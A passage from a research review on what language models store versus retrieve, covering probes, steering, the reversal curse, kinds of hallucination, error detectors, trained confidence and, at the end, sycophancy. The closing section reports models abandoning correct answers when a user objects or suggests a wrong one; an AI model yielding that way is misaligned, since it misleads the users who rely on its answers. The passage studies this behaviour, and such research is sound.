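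Steering may also put a model in an internal state that no prompt can reproduce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that this is almost surely the case under practical assumptions. A steered model's right answer therefore shows what the network can do from an artificial state, but not whether the same information influences its answers to ordinary questions.

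### A checklist of baselines

A claim that hidden states contain more than the outputs should report:

- the score of a classifier that sees only the text of the question and answer, including length, completeness and shared words;
- results for right and wrong answers to the same question, so that question difficulty can't help the probe;
- the logit margin or P(True), both as a ranking and with a fitted cut-off;
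- the model's accuracy with a few worked examples in the prompt;
- a classifier trained on the output logits with the same labels as the probe;
- a control probe trained on labels shuffled within each question;
- a check of the correctness labels by hand or by independent judges, and a test on kinds of question absent from the probe's training data.

A claim that the model uses the information also needs:

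- the effect of removing it, compared with removing the same number of random directions;
- the effect of steering along the probe's direction, compared with random directions and with an ordinary change of prompt;
- the number of wrong answers that become right and of right answers that become wrong, since a count of changed answers can't separate the two;
- the effect of changing only the part of the direction that later layers read.

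## Telling missing facts from facts the model cannot retrieve

Calderon and colleagues asked whether a model that gets a fact wrong never stored it ("empty shelves") or stored it but can't retrieve it ("lost keys"). They define knowledge by what a model writes, so they could also test leading commercial models, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They ran 13 models with and without thinking and collected eight responses per question from each model in each setting, about 4.5 million in total.

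### One fact, ten questions

One example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model counts as encoding the fact if it supplies the club's name after a passage about the band in at least one of two questions. It counts as knowing the fact if it correctly answers all four questions asked without the passage, two about where Oasis played its first show and two about which band played its first show at the Boardwalk. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these and don't affect the profile.

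The results place each fact in one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encodes the fact? | Knows it without thinking? | Knows it with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

A model with a recall failure can name the Boardwalk when it continues the passage, but it can't reliably answer the four questions even after thinking. Another model might answer them after thinking, because thinking brings up Oasis's early days in Manchester. A model that never stored the fact might still infer it from knowing that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk.

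### Storage and recall in 13 models

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 encoded but failed to recall 34% of the facts, and Gemini-3-Pro 26%. With thinking, these figures fell to 12% and 11%. The table gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which divides direct recall by the share of facts the model encoded.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Direct recall, as a share of encoded facts |
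|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 61 |
| Gemma3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 47 |
| Gemma3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 37 |
| Gemma3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 24 |
| Gemma3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 |

Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma3 model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves what a model stores more than what it can access. Calderon said in an interview with Dickson (2026, *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*) that neither a larger model nor more data helps if the facts are already encoded.

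The last column suggests this claim is too strong. Gemma3 1B directly recalled only 6% of the facts it encoded, while Gemma3 27B recalled 47%. The larger models retrieved a larger share of their encoded facts, but had more recall failures because they encoded many more facts. The real improvement may be even bigger, since the few facts a very small model encodes are probably well known.

### Rare facts

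Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, and researchers have usually blamed a lack of capacity. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that leading models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

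However, the encoding test only measures whether a fact is stored at all. When a model passes it for nearly every fact, the test can't show whether rare facts are stored more weakly. A model might pass a test on a weakly stored fact when given a helpful passage but fail without one. In Gemma3 4B, which passed the encoding test for far fewer facts, the gap in encoding between rare and common facts was much larger.

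### The reversal curse

Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on the order in which its training text stated the parts of that fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 different wordings. The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when a question gave the name. For facts that put the name first in training, the model, when given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models can reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the problem lies in using what they learned in training.

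Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it could name the child 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The gap is smaller in WikiProfile, perhaps because many of its facts appear on the web in both orders. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74.0% in reverse. On multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that models encode the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

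Multiple-choice questions can't fully support that inference, because the options let the model answer without recalling the band from the club. Asked which band started at the Boardwalk, a model can recall where each listed band first played. This requires only the link from band to club, which is the direction it learned.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence that models do this. They trained six chat models on the same kind of invented facts, some with the name first and others with the description first. They tested each model with open questions and with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave the right name for a description.

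| Order in the training text | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

When the model had learned a fact with the name first, it could usually pick the right name from a list but hardly ever produce it. It could produce the name for facts it had learned with the description first, but did little better than chance at picking it from a list. This may be because models start from the names in the question and recall what they know about each. When Lin and colleagues asked models to state a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given the description and four names that included his, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer.

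The reversal curse is therefore a retrieval failure in the sense that the model has stored the fact but doesn't produce it when asked an open question. But the model may have stored the fact in one direction only, and changing the training text can help with that. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions.

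### Facts that a model can recite but not use

WikiProfile can't show how a model came to store a fact badly, because outsiders don't know what data leading models were trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled the training data by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as birth date, university and employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

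Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Neither larger models nor more passes through the single biographies solved the problem. Mixing questions into the original training helped, even with one biography per person.

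Probes showed that a model trained on single biographies failed because it had tied the employer to everything that came before it in the text (the birth date, the university and so on) instead of to the person. A nearly linear probe on the model's hidden states did little better than chance at identifying the employer until just before the employer's name appeared, when it was almost always right. In a model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe could identify the employer almost as soon as the person's name had appeared.

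A model trained on only one biography per person would pass Calderon and colleagues' encoding test, because the test passage supplies all the details that precede the fact. But a question that gives only the person's name leaves out most of what the model needs to find the fact. So "encoded" facts can include some that the model won't recall in response to any ordinary question. The remedy for these is better training text. This may partly explain why leading models struggle with rare facts, which tend to appear in fewer wordings.

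Retrieval can also fail when the model has learned the fact well. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw them only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the other saw them in five forms, including questions and answers. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from the same statements. When the prompt was "The capital of X is", each copy got over 99% right. When the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", a format neither copy had seen, the copy first trained only on statements got 0% right and the other got 97.7%.

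The copies had learned the new capitals equally well and differed only in what they had learned before. Earlier practice with currencies, a different kind of fact, raised accuracy on the list form to 90%. Even earlier practice with wrong capitals raised it to 64%.

Jang and colleagues then took the copy that scored 0% and replaced one hidden state, the one just before the answer, with the state that the ordinary statement produces. Accuracy rose to 96.3%. A random state of the same size had no effect. The model already contained the capitals, but the list form had not put it into a state from which it could produce them.

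### Thinking as retrieval

A model can sometimes correct a failed retrieval by thinking before it answers. In models trained to do this, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest, raising Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

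Calderon and colleagues considered two other explanations. One was that thinking might just make responses more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right. But these models also became more consistent, with nearly all of their responses correct on more questions than before. The Gemma3 models, which had no such training and thought only because they were prompted to, became less consistent, so variety may explain much of their benefit.

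Thinking might also let a model deduce the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely because the questions don't require several steps, and because thinking helped much less with facts that weren't encoded. For the best models, though, that comparison includes very few unencoded facts. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 2% of the facts tested, or roughly 40.

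In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested how thinking helps Gemini-2.5-Flash answer 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. In one test, they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered. They conclude that a model can use the extra tokens for computation unrelated to what the text says.

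Ordinary thinking averaged 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler provided most of the gain when the model gave one answer per question. But the study's main measure was whether any of up to 100 answers was right. On this measure, no amount of filler matched ordinary thinking, and on SimpleQA-Verified, using more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

The content of the thinking also matters. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off and put the listed facts in the prompt, leaving out the statement that gave the answer. The model again named Birendra, but when filler of the same length replaced the facts, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, recalled facts helped considerably more than filler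 of similar length, an effect the researchers call factual priming.

A model can also prime itself with false facts. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, but only 32.2% were right when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. Among answers to the same question, those that followed false facts were still wrong more often, but the difference was much smaller.

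Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't help GPT 5.4 mini recall share prices or lottery numbers, which seems to conflict with these results. However, they compared low effort with medium effort, not thinking with no thinking. A lottery draw also has few related facts that could help a model recall it.

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The claim that leading models encode nearly all the facts depends on the passages, which are typically about 100 words long. A passage about a young Manchester band might let a model guess the Boardwalk without remembering anything about Oasis's first show. Such guesses would inflate both the encoding rate and the recall gap, because a model that needs the passage to guess will usually fail without it. If 10 points of GPT-5's 95% encoding rate were guesses, the share of facts it encoded but couldn't directly recall might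 fall from 34% to about 24%. Guesses would have to account for about a third of all the facts to explain the whole gap.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the answer out of the passage, not allowing thinking, and choosing facts that are hard to guess. Leading models still encoded nearly all the facts at the strictest threshold, although a confident guess could also meet that threshold. Gemma3 1B, given the same passages, succeeded on only 14% of the facts, so the passages alone don't usually reveal the answer.

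Stronger models could still be guessing, because they know more about Manchester's clubs and are better at using hints. Also, Gemini-2.5-Pro, itself a language model, judged which facts were hard to guess. A more direct check would test a model on passages about events after its training ended. The model couldn't remember those answers, so its success rate would show how often guessing works.

Jang and colleagues' experiments show at least that extra text alone doesn't help the model retrieve facts. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before a request didn't change which forms of request worked. The last few words before the answer had a much larger effect. In a version of the experiment with five kinds of fact, ending the list item with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4% for the copy trained only on statements.

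Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested the same objection with a much shorter hint. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and had them complete it. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But a hint can also help a model guess an answer it doesn't know. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could easily guess Paris.

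They therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They chose pairs in which the model had given the two tokens about equal probability, and left out questions where the right start was among the model's own likely choices. If the token only narrowed the options, the model should continue both starts with equal confidence. Four models were more confident after the right start in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the corrected errors therefore seem to involve stored facts, though the difference is too small to show how many. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find the answer alone, by trying 36 possible first characters and scoring the results itself, it gained little because it usually scored its own wrong start above the right one.

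## Predicting a model's errors and sorting hallucinations by cause

Researchers usually use "hallucination" to mean a false answer that a model presents as fact, whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and still gets it wrong. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases because they need different remedies. A model that lacks the fact should decline to answer or consult a source, while a model that has it may only need a different prompt.

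### Wrong answers despite knowledge

To test whether a model knows an answer, they put the question after three worked examples and collect six answers, one by greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six are right and as ignorant if none is. They leave out questions with one to five right answers, which are few. In *HACK*, a follow-up study by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), such questions made up only 3% to 5% of two question sets for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

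The "ignorant" group may include facts the model knows. Six wrong answers don't show that a fact is missing, since Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked a correct answer first even though it never appeared in 1,000 samples. The group would also include recall failures.

The researchers ask the known questions again with a different prompt, to get the models to give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. The table shows how often the three models then got them wrong.

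| What comes before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be truthful and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request for help in the voice of some character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story about two students who only need to pass a test, with typos | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

For example, Llama normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate. The instruction may not have caused the switch, because the first three kinds of prompt also contained one worked example instead of three. But the result shows that a model can answer correctly six times out of six and still fail after a harmless change of prompt.

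Some of the errors may also be right answers in different words, because the researchers counted only exact matches as correct. When they checked 40 of the errors by hand for *HACK*, only one was essentially correct. In another study, which included chat models, their strict filters for synonyms, similar spellings and non-answers removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors.

Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, but at most 3.2% of the other errors. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the first group and 5% to 7% of the second.

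Simhi and colleagues take the steering result as confirmation of their labels, since steering adds no facts. But part of the difference comes from how they chose the questions. The model answers the "known" questions correctly under another prompt, so almost any disturbance could bring back some of the right answers, whereas it had already failed the "ignorant" questions six times.

### Why detectors have to be built for each model

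Researchers often train error detectors for different models on the same fixed list of questions, each with a true and a false answer. This works poorly if models make different mistakes. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of models by dividing the number of known facts, or errors, that both models share by the number that at least one of them has. The overlap in known facts was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions, but the overlap in errors on facts that both models knew was only 0.1 to 0.36.

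They then trained linear classifiers to separate errors a model made despite knowing the answer from correct answers. The classifiers always did better when trained on the model's own errors than on a fixed list. Those trained on the model's own errors could also predict an error from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The fixed-list classifiers were no better than chance at this, though the comparison was somewhat unfair because they had been trained on hidden states from the end of an answer.

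It was harder to tell why an answer was wrong. A classifier that sorted answers into "correct", "wrong despite knowledge" and "wrong from ignorance" was right about 50% of the time under the milder prompts and 60% to 70% of the time after wrong examples, compared with 33% for random guessing.

### Confident errors

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that when a model has the right answer but gives a wrong one, it is often still confident. They measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers all mean the same thing. For each measure, the cut-off for "confident" was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

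In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were confident by this standard. Some confident errors would be expected, because any imperfect cut-off leaves some errors on the confident side. But they also tended to recur on the same questions. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random selections of errors. This rules out pure noise, although a model's confidence about a question would probably carry over between similar prompts anyway.

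Post-training made confident errors more common. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the chat version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A model that declines to answer whenever its confidence is low will still make these errors. Linear probes on the hidden states caught more of them, and did almost as well on confident errors as on errors in general.

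### Warnings before the answer

Several studies have trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether its answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, and they predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did.

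Errors are harder to predict from a model's internal state when the model reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting. A linear probe predicted whether a majority vote of five answers would be right with an AUC of only 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76. But in predicting the success rate, the neural network lost more accuracy at high reasoning than the linear probe did. Some of the information may be missing before the reasoning starts, which makes sense if the reasoning itself determines the outcome.

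Predicting errors from hidden states doesn't show that those states contain anything the outputs lack. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a predictor from the text of the question and answer, the output probabilities and the agreement between samples. They then added hidden states from the answer's tokens. This raised the AUC by only 0.004 when Llama 3.1 8B had to recall entries in a cybersecurity catalogue, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement, because a predictor given only the names of the entries reached an AUC of 0.98 for another model.

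### An alarm for planted errors

A probe can also detect that something has gone wrong without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested four small Qwen and Llama models, one of them both with and without thinking, on 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. The prompt included the answer to an earlier step. In some versions this answer was wrong, for example because 1 had been added to it or it had been multiplied by 10.

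Linear probes distinguished corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUC of 0.985 to 0.997. The AUC stayed above 0.91 even on a type of error left out of the training data. But among the corrupted prompts, the same probes did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the planted error would make the model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying.

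That description goes further than the evidence. They trained the probe to recognise corrupted prompts, and a perfect detector of corruption would give every corrupted prompt the same high score, so its AUC for predicting failure among them would be 0.5. A probe trained on the failures themselves might have done better. The planted errors also caused few failures to predict, because the models that answered without thinking got only 23% to 31% of the clean problems right, and the errors lowered this by at most 8 points.

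Similar caution applies to the detection score. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the average of the input vectors, taken before the first layer, reached an AUC of about 0.91. Those vectors show only which tokens are in the prompt, so much of the signal could come from unusual numbers and units.

Goel and colleagues also tested three ways of acting on the alarm. The table adds up their results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems.

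| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four continuations and keep the one the probe rates least error-like | 4 | 1 |

The alarm went off on 96% to 100% of the corrupted problems, including those the model would have solved anyway, so a drastic response could make many right answers wrong. Choosing among continuations was the safest response. On Llama 3.1 8B it corrected four answers and made none wrong, but four is too few to show that it reliably helps. Redoing the previous step cut the alarm rate to 32% to 39% without a matching gain in accuracy, so the error in the final answer often had a different cause from the alarm.

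### Errors that look like correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* presents the main challenge to detecting errors from a model's internal states. Its main example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model give an acceptable completion of "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but it can also lead the model to say that Obama was born in Chicago. If the model retrieves "Chicago" the same way both times, its hidden states may look much the same for the true statement and the false one. An invented birthplace for an obscure person, such as "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, isn't based on such an association.

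To sort errors into these two kinds, the researchers blocked the model's later tokens from using the hidden states of the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", and otherwise "unassociated". Of the 8,787 wrong answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 16% were associated. Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of all answers about the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 1% for those with the least-viewed. Unassociated errors made up 34% and 94%, respectively.

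They then tested how well different scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
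| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The subject's popularity, which can be measured without access to the model, predicts unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do, so much of the probes' success on these errors could come from recognising obscure subjects. On associated errors, popularity and answer probability are useless, and the best probe reaches 0.69. That is too weak to rely on, but it suggests that the hidden states contain information that the answer's probability doesn't. The researchers did not test P(True), which might have done as well as the best probe.

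Some of the difficulty comes from the sorting method, which selects wrong answers that depend on the subject as strongly as correct ones do. The researchers acknowledge this for their attention results, but note that the similarity also appears in hidden states that they didn't use for sorting. At layer 25, for example, the last token's states varied about equally among correct answers and associated errors, and much less among unassociated errors.

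Training the model to refuse had the same problem. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had produced associated errors only to 33%.

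The study didn't test whether the model knows that Obama was born in Honolulu. An associated error can therefore be either an error despite knowledge or a false belief, so the two ways of sorting errors group them differently. This may be why probes did better on confident errors for Simhi and colleagues, who compared right and wrong answers only on questions the model could answer and trained the probes on errors they had induced by changing the prompt.

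Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that associations cause errors of this kind in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They trained three models further on text about pairs of invented people who shared some facts, and varied how often the text linked a shared fact to each person. The more often the fact appeared with one person, the more the models favoured that person when a question mentioned the fact. The effect was large in Ministral-3 and small in Llama-3.2.

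### What trained confidence measures

Developers can also train a model to predict its own accuracy, rather than probing it unchanged. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model estimated the probability it would put on the right option. Without training, the models' stated estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics absent from the training data. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the later estimates came from a linear probe trained along with the model.

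To find out what the models had learned, the researchers compared the estimates with a measure of consistency,

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

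On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although its accuracy was often lower because it favoured the same wrong option every time. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered different specialties from those in training. When models trained on arithmetic estimated their accuracy on science or medicine, their confidence again followed consistency.

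Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns to detect how settled its answer is, which works on any topic, and learns how well it does on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer could from its results. Neither helps much when the model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar topic. Anyone with access to the answer probabilities can directly compute how settled an answer is, so this part of the trained confidence is not hidden knowledge.

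### Matching the remedy to the error

When a model never learned a fact, its best response is to look it up or decline to answer. Internal signals detect these cases fairly well, but training a model to act on those signals can also make it refuse questions it would have answered correctly.

If the model knows the fact but something in the prompt misleads it, changing the prompt can be enough to correct the answer. Tong and colleagues asked models to identify a musician who was on the Warner Bros. label but had no link to the All-Stars. One model chose Eric Clapton, who was linked to the All-Stars, over the correct answer, Rod Stewart, perhaps because it associates Clapton more strongly with the label. Their detector removes the most influential phrase from the prompt and checks whether the model's preference moves to the other candidate. On questions about scientists where Llama 3.1 8B had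 the relevant knowledge, the detector had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for the best probe and 0.59 for the best method that compares repeated answers. The detector needs a second candidate answer to compare with the first.

Comparing several samples of a model's answer is an easy way to detect errors that vary from one sample to the next. On school mathematics problems, where such errors are more common, this method scored 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the best probe and 0.75 for removing phrases.

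A false belief is the hardest case, because the model answers confidently and consistently and has no correct answer for a prompt to bring out. Only an outside source can expose the error. Tong and colleagues attributed almost half of Llama's errors on TriviaQA to false beliefs and only 11% to misleading context, although their sorting rules differed between question sets.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which kind of error a model is about to make. Simhi and colleagues' classifier was right only about half the time under ordinary prompts. Checking an outside source is therefore the safest general remedy, because it can correct all of these kinds of error.

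None of the alarms supplies the right answer. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) states what a probe predicts when it reads only the question x:

p* = Σ (probability of answer a given x) × (1 if a is wrong, 0 if it is right),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If a model asked about someone's spouse puts 30% on the right name and 70% on various wrong ones, p* is 0.7. A perfect probe would report 0.7 and give no hint of the name. Because it scores the question and not the candidates, its K would be 0. A reliable alarm gives away the answer only when there are just two options, as in a yes-or-no question.

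## Testing whether a model that gives in to a user still holds the right answer

To test whether a model still holds the right answer under pressure from a user, researchers first ask it questions neutrally and keep the ones it answers correctly. They then ask those questions again with a user's wrong suggestion or objection added. If the model switches to a wrong answer, which is one form of sycophancy, they compare its hidden states with those from the neutral question.

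Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) give a typical exchange in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. A user asks whether T. rex lived closer in time to Stegosaurus or to humans. The model correctly answers humans. The user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model apologises and switches to Stegosaurus. In one version it adds figures of 70–80 million years for the two dinosaurs and 65–70 million for T. rex and humans. If these figures are the gaps in time within each pair, they support the model's first answer.

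### What survival and overwriting predict

When a model gives in to a user, its hidden states may still encode the right answer, or the user's claim may overwrite that answer, so that the later layers compute a different one.

| Measurement | If the right answer survives | If the user's claim overwrites it |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers under pressure | the right answer is still recoverable | the user's answer leads and the right one is hard to recover |
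| Neutral question later in the same conversation | the model tends to return to the right answer | the model tends to keep the user's answer |
| Neutral question in a new conversation | right answer | right answer |

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) tested whether two models could choose between a user's false assumption and its correction outside the conversation. They chose the correction more than 95% of the time, even for conversations where they had given in on the first turn. That rules out ignorance as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the right answer was still present in the hidden states when the models gave in. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the result outside it would be the same either way. Asking again in the same conversation is more informative, although a model may repeat its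 new answer just to stay consistent.

Another problem with experiments in which the user objects is that the model's correct first answer is still in the text. A probe could find the right answer there even if the model no longer held it. Putting a wrong suggestion in the original question avoids this problem.

### Probes that detect giving in

Most probes in this research learn to detect whether a model gives in to the user. Only a probe that recovers the right answer would show that the model still holds it.

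Genadi and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA. Gemma got 52% of the questions right at first, then dropped 41% of those right answers when the user objected. A linear probe on its hidden states detected giving in with up to 99.6% accuracy. But their examples of giving in and of standing firm both start from a right answer, so the probe only had to detect whether the answer changed, which is already visible in the conversation.

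They also steered the models by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads away from the direction for giving in. The table shows how often the models dropped a right answer.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in the attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

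If the test set had 164 questions, which fits the reported percentages, Gemma went from dropping about 35 of 86 right answers to dropping 31 of 90, which is too small a change to mean much. The effect on Llama is more convincing, but it doesn't show that the right answer had survived internally, because steering could have made the model repeat what it had already written. Steering Gemma along a separate "truthful" direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but didn't make it drop fewer right answers, so resisting a user seems to depend partly on something other than factual accuracy.

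Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In the factual conversations, an assistant corrected a user's false claim. In the opinion conversations, it stayed neutral about a user's strongly held opinion. The user then pushed back, and the model under study replied. Baez and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the reply and tested each probe on both kinds of conversation. The table shows the AUC.

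| Training → test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |

These opinions have no right answer, so a probe trained on them can't have learned to recover one. Yet in Gemma the probe detected giving in on factual questions with an AUC of 0.87, so a high score on factual questions isn't evidence that the model still holds the right answer. The weaker transfer in Llama might mean that giving in on facts involves something specific to facts, or just that the two datasets differ in other ways. The experiment also doesn't show that either model knew the facts, because GPT-5-mini wrote the assistant's original corrections.

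### The sentence where a model turns

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) first checked whether the models knew the answers. Four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered each school science question ten times without pressure, and Duszenko kept the questions a model got right more than half the time. The models then saw the same questions at the end of longer conversations, where the user suggested a wrong answer.

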